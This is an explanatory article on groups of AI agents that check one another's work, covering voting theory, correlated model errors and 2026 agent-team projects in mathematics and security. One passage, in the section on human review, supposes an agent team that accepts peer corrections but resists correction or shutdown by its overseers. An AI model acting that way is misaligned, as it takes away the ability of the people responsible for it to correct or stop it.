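# Collective intelligence and mutual correction among AI agents

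## What is a self-correcting society of agents?

A self-correcting society of agents is a group of AI programs that find and repair errors in one another's work with little or no help from people. Each member runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to continue any passage it receives, which lets it write answers, computer code and instructions. Such groups have written software, proved theorems and searched programs for security holes. In a much looser kind of society, agents with different owners post and reply on a shared website. Writers use "agent", "swarm" and "society" loosely, so the terms need defining before the claims can be assessed.

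### From a model to an agent, and from an agent to a group

An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so that it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. On its own, a language model takes in text and produces more text. In an agent, the surrounding software sends the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a web search, a file editor or a command line. The model replies with a request to use one of them. The software carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model reports that the task is finished or the run reaches a limit on time or money.

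The survey *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (Tran, Dao and colleagues, 2025) calls the model the agent's "brain". The harness is the software around the agents: their tools, message channels, shared files and stopping rules. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a set of experiments by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, lists only the model, the harness and the context (the text the agent has in front of it) as differences between agents.

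An agent team is a set of agents that one operator has given a shared task. The phrase appears in Anthropic's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (2026), in which the researcher Nicholas Carlini had 16 copies of Claude work in parallel on one codebase "without active human intervention". Nine months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) described a team of 1,000 agents.

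An agent society is a larger or more open population than a team, and its members interact over time and often have different tasks or owners. *Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by whether agents are obliged to interact. A team's designer assigns roles and a common objective and makes the members interact, whereas no agent in a society has to read, answer or build on what another has written. The paper's example is MoltBook, a social network on which more than two million agents browse, post and comment. People often use "society" for both, but a result from a team of 16 agents sharing one codebase is poor evidence about two million agents with no such ties.

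### How groups are arranged

In the arrangement most like an ordinary office, a lead agent splits the task and assigns the parts to other agents. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes teammates that research, debug and build in parallel under such a lead. The result depends on how well the lead divides the work.

In a pipeline, each agent has a fixed role and passes its output to the next. For example, one agent writes a specification, another writes the code, and a third tests it. ChatDev, an early system for writing software, worked this way, with the roles and the order of turns set in advance. Tran and colleagues warn of the typical fault of pipelines, in which an early error compounds in every later step.

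Peers can also work without anyone in charge, through a shared forum or database. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents were all told to look for security flaws in 15 software projects and coordinated on a forum. A database can hold more structure than a forum. Agents working on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used Prove2Me, a platform that stores mathematical statements in a tree and records which ones depend on which. DAPLab (2026), a laboratory at Columbia University, reports that attempts without the platform failed because the agents lost track of their progress and duplicated work.

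A fourth possibility is for each agent to work on the whole problem alone. The harness then collects the answers and keeps the most frequent one. This prevents the agents from misleading each other, but also from helping each other.

In a debate, agents see each other's answers and argue over several turns, then either they vote or a judge decides. Experiments have given mixed results on whether debate improves on a plain vote. Working systems often combine arrangements. For example, Anthropic's 45 peer agents had a forum and reviewed each other's findings, but a separate agent had the final say.

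### One wrong figure, four corrections

Mutual correction means agents finding and fixing errors in one another's work. A team can get rid of an error in four main ways, and an invented example shows how they differ. A town council asks a team of agents for a report on its buses. The bus company's table gives average daily passengers in two columns, 41,800 for all days and 48,100 for weekdays only. The agent drafting the report copies from the wrong column, so the draft gives 48,100 passengers for an average day.

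One remedy is for the harness to send the table to five agents separately, ask each for the daily average, and take the majority answer. If three return 41,800 and two return 48,100, the vote corrects the error. This works as long as the agents make their mistakes independently. Five copies of one model may well misread the same confusing column heading and all return 48,100. Errors that several agents make together are called correlated errors, and they make the agents' agreement weak evidence. The same tendency appears in harmless choices. When Anthropic started 30 agents on the same model at the same time to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their branch of the code.

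Critique by a peer needs no majority, because one sound argument is enough if the author accepts it or the critic has permission to edit. For example, a second agent reads the draft and notices that it also gives a yearly total of 15.3 million, whereas 48,100 passengers a day would come to about 17.6 million. It posts the discrepancy, and the drafting agent rechecks the table and changes the figure.

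Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* gives a real example in its timeline of an eleven-day run in August 2026, in which a team of agents produced a complete computer-checked proof. On the third day, one agent was relying on the claim that the coefficients in a certain class of series have bounded denominators. Another agent pointed out that the claim was wrong. The first agent worked through an example, found denominators that grow without limit, and dropped its planned route, but noted that the statement it wanted to prove might still be true. The agents also usually checked that a statement was true as written before trying to prove it, and caught several false ones early. The published excerpts are a selection, made mostly by the model itself, so they show that such corrections happen but not how many mistakes the critics missed.

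Suppose the drafting agent stands by its number, arguing that "an average day" means a working day. When critique doesn't settle a dispute, a team can use an arbiter, an agent whose ruling the harness treats as final. The arbiter reads both sides and picks a number. Anthropic's search for security flaws used an arbiter to decide whether a finding was new and valid after peers had reviewed it. But if the arbiter runs on the same model as the disputants, it may share their blind spot, and no other agent can overrule it.

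The last route is an external checker, a test of correctness that does not depend on what any agent believes or how well it argues. For the bus report, it could be a short script that divides the yearly total by 365 and rejects the draft if the daily figure is more than one per cent off. Programmers have long used test suites for this, and mathematicians have proof checkers such as Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules.

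A checker tests only what someone wrote it to test. If the yearly total in the table is for the wrong year, the script still passes the report. The Fermat project had a similar problem, because Lean can confirm that a statement has a valid proof but not that it is the statement mathematicians meant. Anthropic reports that a separate comparison confirmed that the theorem matched the version in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library.

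### Where a person would stand

Human review means a person examines an output or action and can reject it before it takes effect. In the bus case, an official would read the report after the agents had finished with it and before it went to the budget committee. The official could also step in earlier, for instance by replacing the arbiter. This takes more time, but the official can settle disputes using knowledge the agents may lack, such as what the council meant by "an average day".

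Without the official, all four routes can still run, but their result is final. If the voters, the critic and the arbiter all settle on 48,100 and nobody has written the script, the council plans its bus service around a weekday figure. The harness may keep a full log of the discussion, but an audit of that log a month later can explain the mistake only after it is too late to prevent it. The council can't detect the mistake from the finished report either, because the report looks the same whether the agents agreed on a right figure or a wrong one.

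How much this matters depends on whether something else checks the final result. During the Fermat run, people occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean code beyond the one-line statement of the goal. That risk was tolerable because Lean checked the result. No equivalent tool exists for checking a report on buses or a hiring decision.

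Mutual correction is easily confused with corrigibility, which is an agent's willingness to be corrected or shut down by the people responsible for it. An agent could accept every correction from its peers and still resist one from those people, so good behaviour within a team does not show that the team will yield to people outside it.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea of intelligence as a society is older than language models. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert developed it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1970s. According to *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003), they had built a robot to copy structures of children's blocks and found that no single method of seeing worked well by itself. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), Minsky proposed that one can build a mind "from many little parts, each mindless by itself". Some of these parts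 correct others. Censors block the thoughts that come before a bad action, suppressors block the action itself, and a "B-brain" watches the rest of the mind for faults such as getting stuck in a loop.

Minsky's agents were the size of a simple subroutine, each with one speciality and barely able to understand its neighbours. Language-model agents are nearly the opposite. They are generalists that share a common language and are often copies of one model. In Edge's *Smart Machines*, Minsky described getting different AI programs to cooperate as the problem the book had tried to solve. Agents can now exchange messages easily, but they often lack the variety that Minsky could take for granted.

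Variety is also central to the second precursor of the idea, Surowiecki's *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). The book opens with the scientist Francis Galton at a livestock fair in 1906, where visitors guessed the dressed weight of an ox. The 787 legible guesses averaged 1,197 pounds, and the ox weighed 1,198. (The middle guess, which Galton preferred as a measure, was nine pounds off.) Surowiecki concludes that groups are often smarter than their smartest members "under the right circumstances". The members need different information and must judge independently, and somebody needs a way to combine their judgements. Independence fails in a cascade, where each member follows earlier choices more than its own evidence. Nobody at the fair corrected anybody else's guess. High and low guesses cancelled out in the averaging, so the example is evidence for pooling judgements but not for mutual correction.

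Psychologists later tried to measure the ability of groups directly. In *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010), Woolley, Chabris and colleagues put 699 people into groups of two to five and gave them puzzles, brainstorming, moral judgements and negotiations. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, and in the first of the two studies a single factor accounted for about 43% of the variation. This factor correlated only weakly with the average intelligence of the members (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). Groups scored higher on it when their members read other people's emotions well, and lower when a few people did most of the talking.

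Estimates of the effect's size vary. In the first study, the factor correlated at 0.52 with the groups' results in a game of checkers against a computer, but across 857 groups from eight independent samples, its correlation with such separate tasks was 0.26. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025) pooled 22 studies in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* and found that the factor divides into collective memory, attention and reasoning.

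According to Li and colleagues, developers began giving single language-model agents the ability to reason, act and use tools in about 2022. Teams with assigned roles followed from 2023, when researchers also filled a simulated town with 25 agents. Populations reached the hundreds in 2024 and the millions with MoltBook. The promised capabilities have grown too. Google (2026) advertises a framework in which autonomous teams "collaborate, critique, and iterate over hours or days", and the concept paper *Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2025) envisions artificial communities with their own norms of peer review and self-correction.

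### Two claims to test

Behind these promises stand two separate claims. One is that groups of agents know more than their members. In a trivial sense they must: if ten agents have read ten different files, the facts they hold between them exceed any single agent's share. The claim becomes interesting when the extra knowledge has to reach the group's answer. Li and colleagues write the condition as

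$$g(f_1, \dots, f_n, \mathcal{I}) > \max_i f_i(x)$$

where $f_i(x)$ is the result of agent $i$ working alone on problem $x$, $\mathcal{I}$ is the way the agents interact, and $g$ is the result of the group. The group has to beat its best member, which is a good deal harder than beating the average one. (Woolley and colleagues' factor does not settle the matter, since it ranks groups against other groups.) Li and colleagues also require that no hierarchy or protocol fixed in advance produce the result, a condition that suits open societies and rules out most teams. The inequality itself applies to both. A demanding test of it is the hidden profile, a group task in which the facts that everyone holds favour the wrong answer and the facts that single members hold favour the right one.

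The other claim is that groups of agents repair their own errors. Testing it requires comparing how many wrong answers the agents correct with how many right answers they spoil, without a person fixing the results at the end. Counting only the corrections is not enough, because a critic can also talk another agent out of a right answer.

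## When should many agents judge better than one?

The standard argument for polling many agents instead of one goes back to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet proved a theorem about juries. The theorem gives two exact conditions under which a majority judges better than its individual members. Language-model agents often meet one condition but fail the other, and since 2025 several research groups have measured how badly they fail it.

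### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and a group decides by majority vote. In the formulation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, Condorcet assumed that every voter is right with the same probability $p$, greater than one half. He also assumed that the voters err independently, so that one voter's mistake makes another's no more likely. The chance of a correct majority then rises with the size of the group (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties) and approaches certainty. For a group of $n$ it is

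$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

If eleven agents vote independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. This is the sum of the probabilities that exactly six, seven and so on up to eleven agents are right. The group is 22 percentage points more accurate than any member, even though no member has learned anything from another. The votes behave like tosses of a coin biased towards heads, which may well come up mostly tails in a few tosses but hardly ever will in a long run.

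By the same arithmetic, a group whose members are more often wrong than right does worse than a single member. If each agent is right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven is right only about 25% of the time, and adding agents lowers that further. This can happen even when agents are accurate on average. The agents reading the bus company's table might get nine tables in ten right and still misread this one more often than not, because of its column headings. A majority of a thousand agents would then be more likely to return the wrong figure than a majority of five.

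Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) assumed only that voters tend to be competent, not that they are competent on every question. They concluded that "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups". Adding voters removes only the mistakes that members make separately, so as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the circumstances common to all voters favour the truth, plus half the share on which they favour neither side.

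### Mistakes with a common cause

A secret ballot stops voters from influencing each other, but it doesn't make their errors independent. They can still make the same mistake because they heard the same lying witness or learned the same faulty method. Agents can share even more: the prompt, the documents and, if they are copies of one model, everything the model learned in training.

A simple model shows the effect. With probability $c$, a single draw settles the answer for all the agents at once, and it is right with probability $p$. Otherwise the agents err independently, as Condorcet assumed, and a very large group is then almost certain to be right. Its overall accuracy is

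$$c\,p + (1-c)$$

With $p = 0.7$ and $c = 0.3$, this comes to 0.21 + 0.70 = 0.91. The remaining 9% are cases in which the shared draw is wrong, and adding agents does not correct them.

| Number of agents | Accuracy with independent errors | Accuracy with a shared draw 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 76% |
| 11 | 92% | 86% |
| 101 | over 99.99% | 91% |
| no limit | 100% | 91% |

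In this model $c$ is also the correlation between any two agents' errors, which is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Ladha (1992) studied juries with such correlations in *The Condorcet Jury Theorem, Free Speech, and Correlated Votes*. The higher the correlations, the weaker the guarantee that a majority outperforms its members. Kaniovski (2008) proved that adding members to a jury with positively correlated votes can lower its accuracy until the jury reaches a certain size, after which adding more members raises it.

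### Does diversity beat ability?

If shared mistakes are the problem, an operator might choose agents that differ from each other, even if they are individually less skilled. The best-known argument for this is Hong and Page's *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, the task is to find the highest of 2,000 values. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20. It looks ahead by each length in turn, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of its steps leads to one. Ten solvers picked at random from the 6,840 possible ones did better as a group than the ten best individual solvers.

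Their explanation is that the best solvers are too much alike, so they get stuck in the same places. When the mathematician Abigail Thompson reran the simulation, three of the ten best solvers in one run used the same three steps (6, 10 and 17) in different orders.

Hong and Page also stated a theorem, which *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) illustrates with a small example. Four candidate solutions, a, b, c and d, are worth ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. One solver can improve a to b and c to d, a second can improve only b to c, and a third only a to b. The first solver has the best average result, but if it starts from a, it gets stuck at b, and so does any group of its copies. The first and second solvers together can reach d, because the second can improve b to c.

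Despite Romaniega's example, both mathematicians criticize the theorem. Thompson (2014) objects in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that it does little more than restate its assumptions. These imply that no solver always succeeds alone, that all the solvers together always succeed, and that copies of a solver add nothing, so the full set beats copies of the best one. The formal statement also needs an unlimited supply of copies, which an employer choosing between job applicants doesn't have. Fifty solvers drawn at random from six types will almost surely include all six, while the best fifty out of 10,000 drawn the same way will almost surely all be copies of the best type.

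Thompson also objects that in the simulation, groups built to be as diverse as possible did worse than the median of 200 random groups. The random groups' success may therefore have come from randomness rather than diversity. Romaniega removed the copies of agents, changed some other assumptions and proved a similar-looking theorem in which ability beats diversity.

Two papers defend the theorem against Thompson's criticisms. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls the criticisms "incorrect, misleading, or irrelevant" to the theorem's validity, though it values the point about randomness. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* rejects that point too. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, probably reaches the most useful conclusion, which is that diversity may sometimes beat ability but these models can't reliably show when.

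The assumption that seems least realistic for job applicants fits software fairly well, because an operator can start fifty copies of the best model. Thompson remarks that ten copies of one algorithm, set to paint a house, would paint the same wall ten times. Copies of an agent would vary more, since a model's replies usually involve some randomness. Other assumptions fit agents worse. The theorem requires that no solver ever makes a solution worse and that all solvers agree on which of two solutions is better. A good test suite can come close to guaranteeing both for code, but nothing does so for a report on buses. The theorem is therefore much weaker evidence that a mixed team will do well than that copies will add little.

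### How alike are language models' mistakes?

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options, two models that were both wrong picked the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On a second set, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture were more likely to share errors. So were more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, which suggests that better models alone won't solve the problem.

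Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out what this costs a voting panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A formula from survey statistics turns this into a number of effective votes:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar{\phi}}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar{\phi}$ the average correlation. For this panel the result is 2.18, and with the same correlation even an endless supply of judges would be worth only about 2.6 votes. Independent judges with the same error rates should have reached about 94% accuracy as a group. The panel reached 72.0%, and its best member alone reached 71.8%.

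The "correct" answers in this test were the majority opinions of 100 human annotators, so some of the models' errors may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. But the panel did no better on a separate task with definite answers, where it had 1.99 effective votes. Kohli attributes only about 7% of the gap to difficult questions, meaning those on which people also disagreed. By a rough estimate, panels of human annotators had about twice as many effective votes as the models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

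A vote can also reject correct answers that some members of the group gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. The majority vote scored only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, because models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. This group therefore fails the previous section's condition that a group must beat its best member.

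The newest models show the same weakness. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 of them from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In a set of competition mathematics problems, all 67 were wrong on the same 5.2%, while the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. The estimate rests on just 17 problems, so its size is uncertain, but the excess looks much like the effect of the shared draw in the simple model, where something occasionally misleads every model at once. Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine how often this happens. Voting can't correct these shared errors because no model has the right answer.

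Would mixing model families help? Less than one would hope, according to Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. They looked at how often two models both accept the same false claim, which happens with probability

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho \sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the models' error rates on false claims, and $\rho$ is the correlation between their errors. Only the second term depends on the correlation. When the researchers read the models' verdicts from their internal states, pairing models from different families cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But both models in these mixed pairs still accepted the same false claim 8.9% of the time, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With another way of reading the internal states, mixed pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. If the model from a different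 family makes more mistakes, this can cancel the benefit of the lower correlation.

Choosing models by their measured differences works better than choosing them by company. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared the 200 most diverse groups of models with groups of equal ability. The diverse groups gave fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks and more right answers on nine. The gains were modest, for example 0.9 more correct answers per 100 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge. The exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, where diverse groups gave 4.3 fewer wrong answers per 100 but also 1.2 fewer right ones, and left more questions unanswered. For many purposes that is a good trade, because the operator can at least see when a group fails to agree.

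### Copies of one model

Many agent teams consist of copies of a single model. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, collected 174,384 votes from 28 models on tasks such as checking facts and reviewing code. They assumed that each agent's verdict depends on a score with a part common to all agents and a part private to each, and estimated the correlation $\rho$ between the scores. For freely available models from different families, $\rho$ averaged about 0.6. For repeated runs of the same model, $\rho$ had a median of 1.00 and a mean of 0.84, and a majority vote of three such runs did almost no better than one run.

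In their model, even an unlimited majority keeps an error rate of

$$\varepsilon_\infty = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{\rho}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $p = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.6$, the largest possible group is right about 75% of the time. With $\rho = 0.84$ it is right about 72% of the time. The 91% from the simple model now looks generous. Part of the difference lies in the inputs, since a $\rho$ of 0.6 between scores corresponds to a correlation of about 0.39 between the errors themselves, close to what Kohli measured and above the 0.3 in the table. But even at 0.39 the simple model would promise 88%, because it treats the agents as perfectly independent whenever they don't share a draw.

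Copies also make similar choices when there is no right answer, as when 18 of 30 agents chose the same branch name. In another of the experiments Anthropic published in August 2026, a swarm was free to build anything impressive, and over half of its agents chose either ray tracers, which compute realistic images by following rays of light, or compilers that can compile themselves. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could talk to each other. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission".

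These examples show uniform taste but don't measure error. The agents also had the same model and nearly the same context. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would in the same situation.

Agreement among copies of one model is weaker evidence than it looks. If eleven agents made independent errors, their unanimous answers would be right more than 99.9% of the time. In the shared-draw model, they are unanimous and right in about 22% of cases, and unanimous and wrong in 9%, so a unanimous answer is right only about 71% of the time, which is hardly better than asking one agent. A vote of nine to two would be far stronger evidence, since agents in this model can split only when they have judged independently.

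Kohli's nine judges were right on 90.9% of the items on which they were unanimous and on 63.1% of the rest, so unanimity was some evidence that they were right. But they were still wrong on 9.1% of the unanimous items, compared with about 0.02% if they had been independent.

Operators can at least avoid counting the same opinion many times. *Hidden Clones* (2026) points out that a large family of near-identical models contributes about one effective vote but receives as many votes as it has members. It proposes settling each family's answer first, then giving each family one vote. This doesn't help a team made up entirely of copies of one model, which has to get its variety from what each agent has seen.

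In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz and colleagues, 2026), after a team's task had gone wrong, each agent reviewed the session from its own position and then voted privately on which component had caused the failure. These votes identified the faulty component better than a single evaluator did in all nine combinations of model and benchmark. When the agents read each other's assessments before voting, they tended to converge on the same component, often the wrong one. Discussion can still be worth the loss of independence if the agents share evidence that other voters lack. Hidden-profile tasks test whether they share it.

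## What have agent teams achieved, and would one agent have done as well?

The largest agent teams of 2026 each divided one very long job among their agents, whereas in a vote every agent answers the same question. A computer checked the parts. Teams of this kind solved a famous open problem about fluids and checked two of the most important proofs in mathematics line by line. These projects were demonstrations rather than controlled comparisons, so most of the evidence on whether one agent would have done as well comes from smaller experiments.

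### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive integers $a$, $b$ and $c$ satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ for any whole number $n$ greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof in 1995, and mathematicians expected translating it into Lean to take years. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of dozens of agents translated it in 11 days in August 2026. The team wrote 13 million lines of Lean, more than five times as much as Mathlib contains, and used about six billion output tokens, the words and word fragments that models write.

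During the run, people sent only occasional instructions, such as "push [the] Mazur [theorem] to be done soon", but the agents relied heavily on earlier human work. They followed a published simplification of Wiles's argument, built on Mathlib, and adapted 106 files that Anthropic credits to two earlier projects. Spelling out every step of the argument was still an enormous job, but the agents did not have to find the argument themselves.

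In the early attempts, the agents lost track of the project, and their work supplied only about 7% of the finished proof, excluding boilerplate. The project succeeded after Anthropic moved it to Prove2Me.

On this platform, an agent facing a hard statement can split it into smaller ones and prove that they imply it. The platform adds the smaller statements to its graph, and other agents query the platform for unproved statements that are ready for work. Each statement has its own file, separate from its proof, so many agents can work at once without editing the same files. An agent can also rely on a statement before anyone has proved it, so the agents could work on the steps of a long argument in almost any order, even though the steps depend on each other logically. On the last evening, a proof of the one remaining statement completed the proof of every statement that depended on it, up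 to Fermat's Last Theorem, within seconds.

A shared record also makes it easier to hand work over. One agent passed on a step it had expected to take weeks. The agent that took over finished it in two hours and sixteen minutes, mostly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part.

The second run, which Martin describes, had neither Prove2Me nor a researcher directing the work. A team of 1,000 agents, running on an early version of a newer model, finished in 28.7 hours. It used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long. One agent led and the other 999 helped, but the agents otherwise organised themselves. They claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a SQL database, and submitted their proofs to a shared code repository, where a grader checked them.

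This time Anthropic gave the agents more mathematics at the start: 60 statements to prove (the theorem and 59 milestones towards it), the definitions they use, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas that the first team had already proved. During the run, the harness sent the lead 19 automatic reminders of the time remaining.

The second run was about nine times as fast as the first, but this doesn't measure how much the extra agents helped, because the model was also newer and the milestones set out the steps in advance. Large teams also need more computing resources. When Anthropic ran teams of 100 agents on one shared machine, it had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. Each of the 1,000 agents therefore got its own virtual machine.

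The team finished the second proof faster than one agent could have. A thousand agents working for 28.7 hours add up to 28,700 hours, or more than three years. One agent would have saved some of this time by not waiting for others or repeating their work, but hardly enough to finish in a month. We can't tell from this run whether the team's proof was also better or cheaper than one a single agent would have written, given enough time.

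### Ten thousand agents and a problem about fluids

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For roughly 90 years mathematicians did not know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, meaning that its speed grows without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made the question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. In September 2026 a system of OpenAI agents proved that a flow can break down even when the fluid starts at rest and the force acting on it is smooth. Unlike the Fermat team, these agents had no published proof to follow.

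OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the search. The search began on 1 September with all the open Millennium problems and several others. Agents worked in groups and could message only their own group. Some groups received versions of the Navier–Stokes question that would establish smoothness, and others versions that would refute it. A group of nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem, about fluids without viscosity, in about 50 hours. OpenAI's staff took this as a sign that Navier–Stokes was within reach, so they moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a further trained version of the model when one became available.

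The staff also encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later, the staff used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful insights from each group and add them to other groups' prompts. The group that found the proof had received such insights and had about 10,000 agents running at once. It finished about 88 hours after the first agents had started. Translating the proof into Lean and checking it took another 17 hours with a different model, GPT-6 Astra.

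OpenAI dealt well with the problem of identical copies by giving its groups of agents different questions and keeping them apart for a time before letting them share ideas. But people decided when to do this and which problem to use the agents on. The project is therefore better evidence that a large team can work under active management than that it can run itself.

The agents worked alone for long stretches. On Navier–Stokes they sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens, or one message for every 48,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short book. OpenAI's executives put the cost of solving the problem in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens used on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public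 price of GPT-6 Astra. At that price, the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million.

According to Scientific American, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on a related problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and he alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies this.

This one success doesn't show how many of the 10,000 agents were necessary. Most approaches to finding an unknown proof fail, and a team can try many of them at once. One agent trying them in turn might find the same proof, but only after working through whichever wrong ideas happened to come first.

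### The longest proof in mathematics

In mathematics, a group is a collection of transformations that one can combine and undo, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, and a theorem lists them all. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. In October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a complete version of the proof in Lean, 43.1 million lines long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the company's engineers and mathematicians directed "swarms of dozens of AI agents" for 24 days.

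The agents began with a plan of 108 milestones drawn from 139 papers and books, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues show in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The system then broke the milestones down into about 380 smaller tasks, according to a Chinese news report, Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026). The project page lists 31 human contributors, so there may have been about as many people as agents, though it doesn't give the hours each person worked.

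The published proof needed repairs. Most of the errors were small, such as misprints and missing conditions, but Axiom counted 34 noteworthy departures from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the work produced a new theorem in group theory. Human readers had relied on these papers for decades. Lean checks every step, so a team using it can't skip over a gap as a reader can, and this probably explains the discoveries better than the number of agents does.

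### Forty-five bug hunters

Anthropic's search for security flaws compared a team of 45 coordinating agents with the usual method, in which separate agents each search an assigned piece of code. Both used the model Claude Mythos Preview. The coordinating team found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or 9.9 flaws per million tokens. The separate agents found 21 flaws using 6.5 million tokens, or 3.2 per million.

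Most of this threefold advantage disappears if one counts only flaws in the core directories of each project. Anthropic had told the separate agents to look only there, while the team could look anywhere, and about half of the team's flaws lay outside the core. The team found roughly 4.9 core flaws per million tokens, and Anthropic considers the two methods comparable. This rate understates the team's performance a little because it includes tokens spent outside the core. However, 21 flaws are so few that chance could account for much of the remaining difference.

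The similar yields make sense because one agent's find rarely depends on another's. To find a flaw, an agent has to read some code, suspect a weakness and test for it, which takes about as many tokens whether or not 44 others are doing the same elsewhere. Coordination can stop two agents from searching the same file, but the separate agents' fixed assignments already prevented that.

The team benefited from being free to search where flaws were easiest to find. Its members also built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and they were still finding new flaws at a roughly constant rate late in the run. Separate agents with the same freedom might have done nearly as well, or they might all have searched the same easy places, as copies of one model tend to do. Testing a third group of agents, free to search anywhere but unable to communicate, would show which of these happens.

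The two methods found only 12 of the same flaws. The team missed nine of the 21 that the separate agents found, even though it used four times as many tokens. An operator who wants secure software has reason to run both.

### One agent against a team on the same budget

Early research suggested that simply adding agents improves performance. The 2024 MacNet study linked agents into networks, the largest with more than a thousand, and reported that performance followed a logistic curve as the network grew, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. Even if that is right, beyond some point more agents use more computation but barely improve performance. Later work found no single pattern of this kind that held across tasks.

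*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared teams with single agents more strictly. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations of model, task and arrangement. Each team had at most four agents. Prompts and tools were the same throughout, and a single agent could take as many steps as a whole team.

Some teams had a lead agent, some consisted of peers who debated, and some combined a lead with messages between peers. In a fourth kind, the agents worked separately and a final step joined their outputs. The table gives the single agent's success rate and the relative change with the best and worst kinds of team.

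| Task | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (lead) | +57% (separate) |
| Finding information on the web | 31.8% | +9.2% (peers) | −35% (separate) |
| Office tasks with 16 tools | 62.9% | +5.6% (peers) | −11% (separate) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (separate) | −19.2% (lead) |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (lead and peers) | −14.9% (separate) |
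| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (lead and peers) | −70.0% (separate) |

The average change across all tasks and kinds of team was −0.3%, so a typical team was no better than one agent with the same number of steps. But the average includes very large gains and losses.

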